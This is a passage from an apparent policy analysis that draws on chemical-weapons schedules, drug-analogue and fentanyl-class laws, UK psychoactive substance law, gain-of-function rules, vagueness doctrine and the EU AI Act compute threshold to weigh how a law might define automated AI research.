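The treaty's members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks to the strictest schedule, and the change took effect in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* describes it as the first change to the treaty. The new entries covered whole families of molecules, but in August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that appears to have belonged to a branch the entries missed. The list was again out of date, while the general definition had needed no change. UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, asks whether the amendment solved the treaty's compliance problems or only masked them for a while. That doubt is fair, because no definition can stop a government that denies having the poison.

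A drafter of AI rules could take the same approach, using a broad definition for the prohibition and a list of activities for inspectors to monitor. Purpose would be a less useful test for AI than for chemicals. A waterworks and a militia want chlorine for different purposes, but a laboratory making a slightly better chatbot and one starting a runaway cycle of self-improvement may both sincerely want a better model. The rules would therefore have to rely mostly on an equivalent of "types and quantities". For example, a company that said its agents were only fixing bugs would have to explain why they were using a third of its computing power.

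A broad definition written for governments can also cover too much when a criminal law applies it to individuals. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025) describes how prosecutors used the US chemical weapons statute against a woman who had put caustic chemicals on things that another woman, pregnant by her husband, was likely to touch. Read literally, the statute covered this, because the chemicals could cause permanent harm and her purpose was not peaceful. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to read it that way because Congress had been thinking of war, assassination and terrorism. A legislature that means to regulate only a few large AI laboratories should write that limit into the definition rather than rely on a court to infer it.

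### Drugs that resemble illegal drugs

The US Controlled Substances Act lists illegal drugs by name, with the most strictly controlled in Schedule I. For years, chemists avoided it by selling slightly altered versions of listed drugs that were not themselves listed. In 1986 Congress passed the Analogue Act, which treats a "controlled substance analogue" as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it. An analogue's chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest schedules. Its effect on the nervous system must also be substantially similar or stronger, or the seller must intend or claim that it is.

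Babcock (1992) explains in *United States v. Forbes* that the House version of this definition had the word "and" between the structure test and the effect tests, but the final Act inexplicably left it out. If the tests were read as three alternatives, the definition would cover coffee, which is a stimulant, and powdered sugar that someone passed off as cocaine. Babcock, a federal judge in Colorado, rejected that reading. In at least two later cases, the government accepted, for the purposes of those cases, that it had to prove similarity of structure.

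The defendants in *Forbes* had allegedly sold a drug called AET. A pharmaceutical company had marketed it as an antidepressant in 1960 and withdrawn it because of side effects, but anyone could still buy it by post from chemical suppliers. Prosecutors charged that it was an analogue of two listed hallucinogens, DMT and DET. One chemist from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) testified that the three drugs were similar because they belong to the same chemical family. Another DEA chemist testified that they were not, because they differ in a group of atoms around the nitrogen. Two university pharmacologists agreed with him. The witnesses disagreed about how to compare molecules and about whether these drugs were similar.

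Babcock dismissed the case. He held that the definition was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET, since nobody could have known beforehand whether selling it was a crime. He was equally troubled by the prosecutors' reversal. In 1990 their office had declined to charge one of the defendants for the same conduct because of the disagreement among chemists, and he found that only the prosecutors and their choice of chemist had changed since. The government settled AET's status the following year by adding it to Schedule I.

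*Forbes* has had little influence on appeals courts. In 1996, one rejected a similar challenge from defendants who relied on it, in a decision reproduced by Justia. Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano (2024) write in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that appeals courts have uniformly rejected vagueness challenges to the Analogue Act, citing decisions from seven circuits. They wrote as the government's lawyers, but the decisions are real, and a drafter can reasonably assume that "substantially similar" usually survives vagueness challenges.

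The ban on drug analogues remains enforceable even when the chemistry is disputed. Benjamin Galecki and Charles Burton Ritchie made "spice", a smokable product containing synthetic relatives of the active ingredient in cannabis. The industry first used JWH-018. Manufacturers switched to AM-2201 when the government moved to ban JWH-018 in 2011, and many switched to XLR-11 in 2012 as a ban on AM-2201 approached. Prosecutors charged the two men with selling XLR-11 as an analogue of JWH-018, and a jury convicted them.

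In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the defendants' lawyers, Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024), asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, pointing out that the prosecution's own chemist had accepted that reasonable chemists could disagree with him. A former DEA chemist had testified for the defence. The trial judge told the jury that "substantially similar" had only its everyday meaning, which gives jurors little help in comparing diagrams of molecules. In Texas, another jury had acquitted a shop and its owners of every analogue charge for selling the same product. The two juries heard different evidence, including about what each defendant knew, so the verdicts don't prove that the definition was the problem, but they do show how hard it was for a seller to predict the outcome.

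In *USA v. Galecki* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions on the drug charges. According to Prelogar and colleagues, it read the Act to require that two molecules share common components "to a large degree or in the main". The Supreme Court had distinguished those two meanings of "substantial" in *Pierce v. Underwood*, and the Ninth Circuit joined them with "or". It also suggested that one way to prove similarity is to show that the molecules share a large core and that the remaining differences don't materially change how the drug behaves. This is clearer than the everyday meaning, but the ruling came more than ten years after the men sold the drug.

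### What a drug seller has to know

Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video shop in Virginia. He labelled some of them "not for human consumption" and others as free of listed drugs and their analogues. At his trial, the judge told the jury that it could convict him if he knowingly sold a substance with effects similar to those of an illegal drug and meant people to take it, even if he knew nothing about the powders' legal status or chemical structure.

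The Supreme Court held in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), reproduced by FindLaw, that the government must prove the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. It can do so in two ways. It can show that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, as with a courier who knows that a white powder is illegal but not which drug it is. Or it can show that he knew the features that make the substance an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act, under the usual principle that ignorance of the law is no defence.

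Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed with part of this. He thought the word "knowingly" in the statute also applied to the drug's legal status, so knowing a drug's identity should not always be enough. He gave the example of dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, which are both cough suppressants that people also take recreationally, though the law controls only hydrocodone. His point matters more for AI than for heroin, because heroin is widely known to be illegal, whereas an engineer could know exactly what an AI agent did on a project without knowing that a new law covered it.

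### Fentanyl and its chemical relatives

For variants of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, Congress replaced the similarity test with a definition based on chemical structure. The government had temporarily controlled "fentanyl-related substances" as a class since February 2018, and a July 2025 law made that control permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

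The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) lists five possible changes to fentanyl, such as attaching certain groups of atoms to one of its rings or replacing another ring with a different kind. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl only by one or more of these changes. A chemist with ten options at each of the five places, including "no change", could make 10⁵ = 100,000 molecules. All except fentanyl itself, which the law already lists separately, would be in the class, including thousands that nobody has ever made.

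This class is broad, but its boundary is exact. Two chemists who disagree about whether a molecule is "substantially similar" to fentanyl should agree on whether it has one of the changes listed in the definition, and neither has to test it on a person or an animal. The attorney general may publish a list of substances that meet the definition, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the law still controls a substance that meets the definition and is missing from the list. The list therefore gives people notice without limiting what the law covers. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention are similar in that they guide inspectors but don't define what counts as a chemical weapon.

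The drawback is that chemical structure is only a proxy for danger. Human Rights Watch's *Vote NO on the HALT Fentanyl Act (H.R. 467)* (2023), a letter from 158 organisations about an earlier version of the bill, objected to what it called a flawed class definition with no way to remove inert or harmless substances. SSDP (2025), an American student group that campaigns for drug reform, said the bill attached mandatory minimum sentences to potentially thousands of substances. Some substances in such a class could even be useful. Naloxone, the standard antidote to an opioid overdose, differs from the opioid oxymorphone by one small group of atoms on the nitrogen. A similar rule written around oxymorphone could easily have banned naloxone before anyone discovered what it did.

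Supporters answer that waiting to test each new drug leads to deaths. Westlake (2025), in *Combatting Existing and Emerging Drug Threats*, testified that class-wide control, which Wisconsin introduced in 2017, was a proven way to stop the creation of new fentanyl-related drugs. It may well stop new variants, but a dealer who gives up on them can go back to ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal, so a fall in new variants is weak evidence that fewer people are dying.

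The objectors' strongest point is that there is no quick way to exempt what a broad class wrongly covers. A legislature can accept some over-inclusion if someone has the power to correct it quickly. For example, an AI rule covering every system that proposes changes to a model's training method would include some harmless tools, so it should let a regulator exempt them once evidence shows they are harmless.

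### Britain's ban on anything psychoactive

The United Kingdom went further with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which covers any substance capable of producing a psychoactive effect, whatever its structure. A substance has such an effect if it changes a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament passed the Act because manufacturers kept designing new "legal highs" while it banned existing ones one at a time.

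The definition alone would have banned beer and tea, so the Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and ordinary food, as well as drugs that older laws already control. Producing, supplying, importing or exporting anything else that fits the definition is a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years. Possession for personal use is legal outside prison. Officials no longer have to identify each new harmful substance, but the exemptions have to cover every harmless one. That is manageable for food and drink, which has mostly been around for a long time, but it would be harder for AI tools, because companies release new ones every week.

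It was hard to prove that a substance was psychoactive. The government's drug advisers had warned in 2015 that the only conclusive evidence is how a substance affects people who take it, and giving it to people to produce evidence for a trial would be unethical. Prosecutors had to rely largely on laboratory tests of how a substance acts on receptors like those in the brain. The advisers also thought that poppers, which many people inhale at nightclubs, fell outside the Act because they widen blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. The government accepted this, but in 2018 the Court of Appeal held in a case about nitrous oxide (laughing gas) that an indirect effect was enough.

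It was also unclear whether the exemption for medicines covered nitrous oxide. Hospitals use the gas as an anaesthetic, and in the summer of 2017 two prosecutions of people accused of planning to sell it at festivals collapsed because it seemed to be an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal ruled that October that canisters meant for recreation were not medicines. The court in effect applied a purpose test like the one for chlorine, and Parliament could have written such a test into the exemption from the start.

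The November 2018 official review by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the Act, found that the open sale of these drugs had largely ended, with more than 300 shops closing or no longer selling them, but that street dealers had taken over much of the trade. Use had fallen in the general population, except for nitrous oxide, while use of synthetic cannabinoids remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The government had banned many of those cannabinoids under its older drug law in December 2016, so nobody can be sure how much of the change came from the new Act.

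The Act worked best against shops, which had addresses, owners and something to lose. Many closed without a trial, so prosecutors rarely had to prove that the stock was psychoactive. Large AI laboratories are more like the shops than the street dealers, which is an argument for broad wording. But a laboratory would be much more likely to fight over the definition, because it would have little left if it gave up AI research, whereas a shop could replace legal highs with other products.

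### Research with a dangerous expected result

Rules for pathogen research have to apply before a dangerous pathogen exists, because a list of dangerous viruses can't include one that a scientist is about to create. "Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and governments worry about the kind that could make a virus deadlier or more contagious.

The US government's May 2024 policy covered federally funded research based on its "reasonably anticipated" results. One category covered work on listed agents and toxins that could be expected to produce any of nine outcomes, such as resistance to treatment, if someone could misuse the results to do serious harm. The other covered work on any pathogen with pandemic potential, listed or not, if the work could be expected to make the pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity in people, and so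 pose a significant threat. An outcome was reasonably anticipated if scientists in the field would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They didn't have to be confident that it would happen, but highly unlikely outcomes didn't count. The researcher made the first assessment, and then the institution and the funding agency reviewed it.

President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect. Under the order, the White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace the policy, and agencies had to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order's definition covers research activities on infectious agents and toxins if the activities could have "significant societal consequences" and "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or altering which species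 it infects. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The two definitions cover different experiments. If a team swaps genes between flu strains to develop a vaccine, and most virologists would put the chance of a more contagious virus at one in ten, the 2024 policy would probably have required a review before the work began. The order's definition, read literally, would apply only if that virus appeared, because the team isn't trying to create it. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. If a similar accident happened unexpectedly with a human virus, the order would cover the work as soon as someone saw the result. The 2024 definition would not have covered the original experiment, though it could have covered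 any attempt to repeat it.

The order's 120-day deadline for a replacement policy passed in September 2025 without one, so agencies applied the order's short definition directly. In July, *Nature* had reported that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, had suspended dozens of pathogen studies. The order does not define "significant societal consequences," so a scientist planning a tuberculosis experiment had to guess how an official would read the phrase. A scientist who guessed wrong would lose a grant but would not face prison.

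For a law on automated AI research, the most useful phrase in these rules may be "reasonably anticipated". The law could cover a project if people who build AI models would see a non-trivial likelihood that it will produce a system able to do AI research without supervision. Nobody would have to separate the AI's contribution from the engineers', and the rule would apply before the system existed. The law should also include the order's word "achieve", so that a laboratory that unexpectedly built such a system would have to stop and report it. But virologists can base their expectations on decades of experiments, whereas AI researchers disagree much more about what the next model will be able to do. "Non-trivial" could mean 1 per cent or 20 per cent, so a drafter should choose a figure or say who will.

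### When a criminal law is too vague

An agency can suspend a grant under an imprecise definition, but American courts require more precision in criminal laws. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a criminal law is unconstitutional if it is so vague that ordinary people don't get fair notice of what it punishes, or so lacking in standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement. The law in *Forbes* failed both tests.

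*Johnson* was about a law that raised the minimum sentence to 15 years for some people caught with a gun if they had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. A violent felony included any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime, such as attempted burglary, and then estimate its risk. One judge might picture a fight with the homeowner, while another might picture the burglar running away when somebody shouted. The law also didn't specify how much risk was "serious". After nine years and five cases, the court gave up and held that the law was too unpredictable because it left unclear both how to measure the risk and how much was enough, though either uncertainty alone might have been tolerable.

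The court had no general objection to laws that apply a standard of degree, such as "substantial risk", to what a defendant actually did. But it rejected the argument that a vague law is valid because some cases are clear. It recalled that a law against "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices had been too vague, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly be unreasonable.

A law that made it a crime to use an AI system "substantially involved in designing another AI system" would pass one part of this test, because a jury would assess a real project rather than an imaginary average one. It would do badly on the rest. If agents wrote 90 per cent of a model's code but made only two of the 20 main design decisions, the prosecution's expert would measure involvement by code and the defence's expert by decisions, much as the chemists in *Forbes* couldn't agree on how to compare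 molecules. The jury would then have to decide how much involvement was substantial, so the law would combine the two kinds of uncertainty that led the Court to strike down the one in *Johnson*.

Even so, a court might not strike the law down. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, criticizes the Supreme Court for failing in over a century to give an intelligible standard for deciding which laws are too vague. The record of the Analogue Act suggests that judges tolerate considerable vagueness. A laboratory whose agents ran a whole project alone would probably lose a vagueness challenge, since it could hardly claim to be surprised that the law applied. A laboratory whose engineers approved every change would have a much better chance, at least of having the law declared vague as applied to it.

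A court might also uphold the law by reading it narrowly. The Congressional Research Service recounts that Congress made it a crime to deprive people of "honest services", and that in *Skilling v. United States* the Supreme Court limited the phrase to bribes and kickbacks to avoid a vagueness problem. Under the rule of lenity, courts also resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Judges could therefore decide that "substantially involved" covers only projects that AI carried out almost alone. If the legislature had meant to include supervised coding, that reading would exclude most of what it intended to cover.

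The simplest fix is to remove one of the two uncertainties. A statute could name the measure, such as the share of listed design decisions that an AI made, and let the jury decide what share is "substantial". It would be better for the statute to set that share too. HALT shows that a definition can cover thousands of unknown cases and still give people a way to check whether theirs is covered.

### Adding a knowledge requirement

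If an American criminal statute doesn't specify the defendant's state of mind, courts generally require at least knowledge, according to the Congressional Research Service, except for a limited class of regulatory offences. A legislature that wanted to punish people for AI involvement they didn't know about would therefore need to say so plainly, and the law would then catch people who had done nothing blameworthy. An engineer who kept a computing cluster running could be guilty because, without the engineer's knowledge, AI agents were choosing the experiments. So could a small company that bought training data without knowing that an AI had designed it for training.

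A knowledge requirement would protect both of them. Under the two routes in *McFadden*, prosecutors could convict a research director who knew that the law covered the project, perhaps because a lawyer had told her. They could also convict a director who had never heard of the law but knew what the agents were doing, if those facts met the definition. Roberts's view would leave only the first route. A legislature that preferred his view could require the defendant to know that the project was covered.

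Courts worry less about vagueness when a law requires knowledge, and Babcock dismissed *Forbes* partly because there was no such requirement. The Supreme Court has since supplied one in *McFadden*, so that part of his reasoning is out of date. But a knowledge requirement can't fix a test that has no settled meaning. As the Court observed in *McFadden*, in a passage that Prelogar and colleagues quote, requiring the defendant to know about the similarity would "do nothing to cure that infirmity" if "substantially similar" were indeterminate. A director who knows that agents wrote 90 per cent of the code and made two of 20 design decisions still can't know whether that is "substantial" if the law doesn't specify what to count.

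The requirement also gives people a reason to stay ignorant. When a DEA agent asked Ritchie whether he knew that people smoked his product, he replied that he sold it as incense or potpourri. He said of what buyers did with it, "I don't know and I don't want to know." The jury had strong evidence against him, including secret storage units and a price about 90 times that of ordinary potpourri. A laboratory manager who told her staff not to record how they used AI might leave much less evidence. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors have to prove that the person suspected the truth and took steps to avoid learning it. A separate duty to keep records, enforced with civil fines, would make it harder to stay deliberately ignorant.

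Another answer would be a lower standard. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act applies to suppliers who "ought to know or suspect" that a substance is psychoactive, but only if they also know, or are reckless about whether, someone is likely to take it for its effects. In the United States, carelessness is generally not enough for a crime, so recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, is a more realistic choice. It would cover a manager who suspected that her agents had taken over the research and carried on without checking, but not an engineer who had no reason to suspect anything.

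It may be fairest to make the crime depend on a warning. Ritchie contacted the authorities when he learned that they had searched his warehouse. According to Felman and colleagues, the agent who toured his Florida facility the next day told him that he seemed to be taking the steps needed to comply with the law. Prosecutors later charged him over sales he had made before the search. An AI regulator could instead send a laboratory written notice that a named project falls within the law, with a right to a quick appeal, and only work that continued after the notice would be a crime. The definition behind the notice could then be fairly broad, because nobody would go to prison for misreading it. But a laboratory would escape punishment for any work it finished before the regulator noticed, so the regulator would need to hear about projects early.

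## Laws that make the developer or importer prove it is outside the rule

The European Union's AI Act requires a company that plans to train a very large model to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass a set amount of computation. This gives the regulator early notice of large training projects. The law then presumes that the model belongs under the strictest rules, and a company that disagrees has to show why. Other laws put a much heavier burden of proof on chemical companies and on importers of goods from the Chinese region of Xinjiang, and they have been in force long enough for the drawbacks of such a burden to be visible.

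### The presumption at 10^25 operations

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Providers of models in this group must test them for dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

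That is a broad class, and deciding whether each new model belongs to it would take a long argument about test scores, so the Act adds a compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For most large language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^25.

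The Sanders-Casar bill and California's SB 27 use the same figure, but here a model above it can still be exempt from the strict rules, and the Commission can apply those rules to a model below it.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best available "initial filter". A company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities, and the firm that rents out the chips can check it without learning trade secrets. But they think compute is too crude to determine which safety measures a company must ultimately take, and they want companies to be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. A presumption that a company can rebut fits that advice fairly well.

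### What the provider has to show

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before a large training run begins, because companies reserve chips months in advance. A provider whose estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total, because later training could take the model past the threshold.

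The provider can attach an argument that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept it. In practice the provider seems to carry the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. Under the guidelines, it bears "the burden of adducing evidence", which sounds like production only, but under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission must reject a poorly substantiated argument if the provider "was not able to demonstrate" its case. The guidelines also set a fairly high standard, since the argument must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

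The natural evidence is benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leading models. A provider that notifies before training has no results yet, so the Commission also accepts forecasts, such as projections from smaller models. The provider then has to persuade the regulator that a model it hasn't built, and is about to spend a great deal of money on, will not be among the best.

A provider can't prove it is outside the rule by pointing to its safeguards, because the European Commission regards these as part of managing a systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. Otherwise, nearly every laboratory would claim that its own precautions had made the law unnecessary.

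Filing an argument doesn't suspend the strict duties. If the Commission is inclined to refuse, it gives the provider a draft decision and a chance to respond. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end that day, but the provider must report any substantial change in the facts it relied on.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. Article 52 does not provide for reassessment when a provider's original rebuttal fails, so that provider would presumably have to go to court.

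### A threshold from 2023

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, inspect models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). No public report describes a provider rebutting the presumption, so there is no public evidence of how hard that is.

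Providers may soon have more reason to try to prove that they are outside the rule. About 20 models seemed to have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens more were likely to follow within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), took effect in July without changing the threshold.

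An old threshold causes a problem here because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models. If those models have moved far ahead, a model that used slightly more than 10^25 operations no longer meets that definition, and the "exceptional" argument applies to a large share of the models that newly cross the threshold. Either the Commission works through many rebuttals or companies accept duties that lawmakers meant for others. A small company might well accept the duties because complying would cost less than contesting them.

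The Commission can change the number, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It isn't obvious whether the number should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but Heim and Koessler also give two reasons to raise it. Cheaper computing brings more small developers above the threshold, and experience may show that models of that size do little harm.

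### What counts as training

A compute threshold can miss a capable model if the count leaves out some of the computation that made it capable. A developer can move computation from the main training run to later training, build on what an older model has learned, or let the finished model use more computation when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adjusting the count for all of these. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and other material changes along with the original training. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models that had learned from a larger one, even if their own training was small.

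Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 against counting compute used after the main training run. They said that the known relationship between compute and performance describes only that run, that later training usually added about 1 per cent and at most about 14 per cent, and that measuring compute again after every adjustment would be a nuisance. Repeated measurement would still be a nuisance, but laboratories have since moved much more of their training into the later stages, so leaving those stages out would now make the count far less accurate.

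The EU counts "cumulative" compute. The guidelines sort the main cases as follows.

| Computation | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating training data that anyone can obtain | No |
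| Testing the model for dangers | No |
| Training a separate model that this one learns from | No |
| Experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans" | No |

The last row has an unexpected consequence for automated AI research. If engineers run a hundred small experiments and use what they learn to design a better training method, the experiments don't count. If AI agents run the same experiments and apply the lessons themselves, no human has learned anything, so on a literal reading the experiments do count. The Commission was probably thinking of ordinary research when it wrote the exception, but under its wording the result depends on who learned the lesson, which is a more precise test than whether the AI was "involved". A laboratory would likely argue that its staff had read the agents' summary, but the word "only" makes that argument weak if the agents had already used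 the lessons.

Providers may estimate their total by any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith for a run that used 1.04 × 10^25, and stay under the threshold. But the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a provider has less room than SB 27 would give it to choose a measure that lowers its total.

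### Two numbers that only guide

The guidelines contain two more thresholds that aren't in the Act. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

The lower threshold helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission considers this likely if training used more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. A draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models in its examples were research projects by academics and non-profits, which it didn't think the Act should cover. Its final examples are eight models with roughly a billion parameters, but the largest used almost nine times as much computation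 as the smallest, so no exact threshold could have fitted them well.

The Commission therefore lets the facts override this number in both directions. A system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and a smaller model is general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad. This approach is sensible under uncertainty because most companies get a quick answer and unusual cases get a closer look.

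Under the other threshold, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes use more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the company takes on a provider's duties once its changes use more than 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations.

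The European Commission chose a fraction because adding a given amount of new data to a large model takes more computation than adding it to a small one. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute. The final text of California's SB 1047 used fixed amounts of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for a similar purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning towards a threshold once it uses 15 per cent of the original compute, because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2 per cent at roughly that point.

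The one-third rule is useful to a drafter defining "substantially involved" because it sets a number for how much somebody must contribute before the law treats the result as theirs. Its weakness is that it measures the size of a change rather than its effect. A company can remove a model's safety training with a brief period of further training, and the rule would still classify it as a customer.

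The Commission's guidelines also define when a developer's own model becomes a different model. A model begins with its main training run and remains the same model whatever the same provider does to it afterwards. An AI that fine-tunes itself is therefore changing the same model, while one that designs the next main training run is building a new one. Khanna's planned ban on self-improvement does not define when a model becomes a different one. A statute on automated research could adopt the Commission's definition and then specify whether it covers changing the same model, building a new one, or both.

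The Act is less useful as a template for regulating AI that developers never release. Its duties depend on placing a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market. These may be the models that matter most for automated research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they never release publicly may still fall under the Act, but a rule aimed mainly at internal use should not leave that uncertain.

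### California and New York allow no argument

California's SB 53 also starts from a numerical threshold, but a company can't rebut its coverage by showing that its model is harmless. The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a dangerous model trained with fewer operations is not covered. A company that trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

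New York's RAISE Act works in a similar way. The version that passed the legislature set a threshold of $100 million in company spending on training. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature had agreed to amendments replacing this with a $500 million revenue threshold, which brought the act close to California's law.

Revenue is a poor proxy for danger, because a start-up that raises billions from investors before it sells anything would escape the heavier duties. But like the spending test in SB 27, a revenue test is easy to apply, and no official has to weigh benchmark scores. Mistakes also do less harm than they would under a ban. The laws mostly require companies to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, so a company wrongly included loses some staff time. The EU's duties are heavier, so the case for letting a company contest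 its classification is stronger there.

### The exemption in SB 1047

California nearly adopted a much more demanding test in 2024. The early text of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability". Such capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage through a cyberattack, when that would have been much harder without the model.

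The developer had to allow for a safety margin and for what others might add to the model later, and to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. The developer had an easier route if the model would perform no better on the relevant benchmarks than models already known to be outside the strict rules. A developer that made an honest mistake could avoid liability by reporting it promptly and shutting the model down until it complied.

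The May 2024 version was also written to keep the compute threshold from going out of date. Pistillo and Villalobos recount that it covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test tracked danger more closely than a fixed threshold would, but a developer would have had to predict its model's performance to learn whether the law applied.

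Critics of the bill, especially start-ups and people who release models for free download, objected that nobody could honestly rule out such a possibility. They had a good point, because a developer can show that a model failed a hundred tests of its ability to help a bioweapons maker, but not that it would still fail after someone else retrained it. Lawmakers dropped the exemption that summer. The final text covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or expensive modifications of them, and mainly required their developers to take reasonable care. Newsom vetoed the bill.

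The EU's comparison with the most advanced models is far easier to satisfy than SB 1047's exemption would have been. Both require the developer to prove a negative, but test scores can support the claim that a model is worse than the leading ones, and they can't support the claim that it could never help cause a disaster.

### Goods from Xinjiang

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act sets a standard of proof that is close to impossible to meet. Since June 2022, US customs officers have presumed that any product made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, was made with forced labour and is therefore illegal to import. To win an exception, the importer must answer all of the officers' questions and prove by clear and convincing evidence that nobody was forced to make the goods.

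In the law's first two years, customs reported no importer that had met this standard. The evidence was very hard to get. Several international auditing firms had announced in 2020 that they would stop inspecting labour conditions in Xinjiang because workers there could not speak freely. Many of the law's supporters were content with this because they saw the presumption as a practical way to ban the region's goods.

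Importers fared better when they argued that the law didn't apply to their shipments. An importer can ask customs to review whether a shipment has any connection with Xinjiang or a listed company, and the clear and convincing standard doesn't govern that question. By the summer of 2025, customs had stopped roughly 16,000 shipments worth about $3.7 billion. It had refused entry to roughly 10,000 of them and released most of the others through this kind of review. The dispute therefore moved from whether anyone had been forced to work to where the materials had come from, which importers can show with invoices and shipping records.

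Preparing those records is expensive. A clothing importer may have to trace a shirt back through the sewing factory, the weaver and the spinner to the farm that grew the cotton, and solar companies have to trace their panels back to the quartz. Large solar manufacturers responded by setting up separate supply chains for the American market and selling their other panels elsewhere. Doing so complied with the law and kept a good deal of suspect material out of the United States, but it is weaker evidence that fewer people in Xinjiang were forced to work.

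Small importers had a harder time complying. A big retailer can tell its suppliers to produce their records or lose the contract, but a shop that orders a few hundred shirts can't, and it may have to pay for storage while customs holds the shipment. Until 2025, parcels worth less than $800 could also enter with little paperwork, so sellers who shipped directly to consumers faced much less scrutiny than the shops they competed with.

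### "No data, no market"

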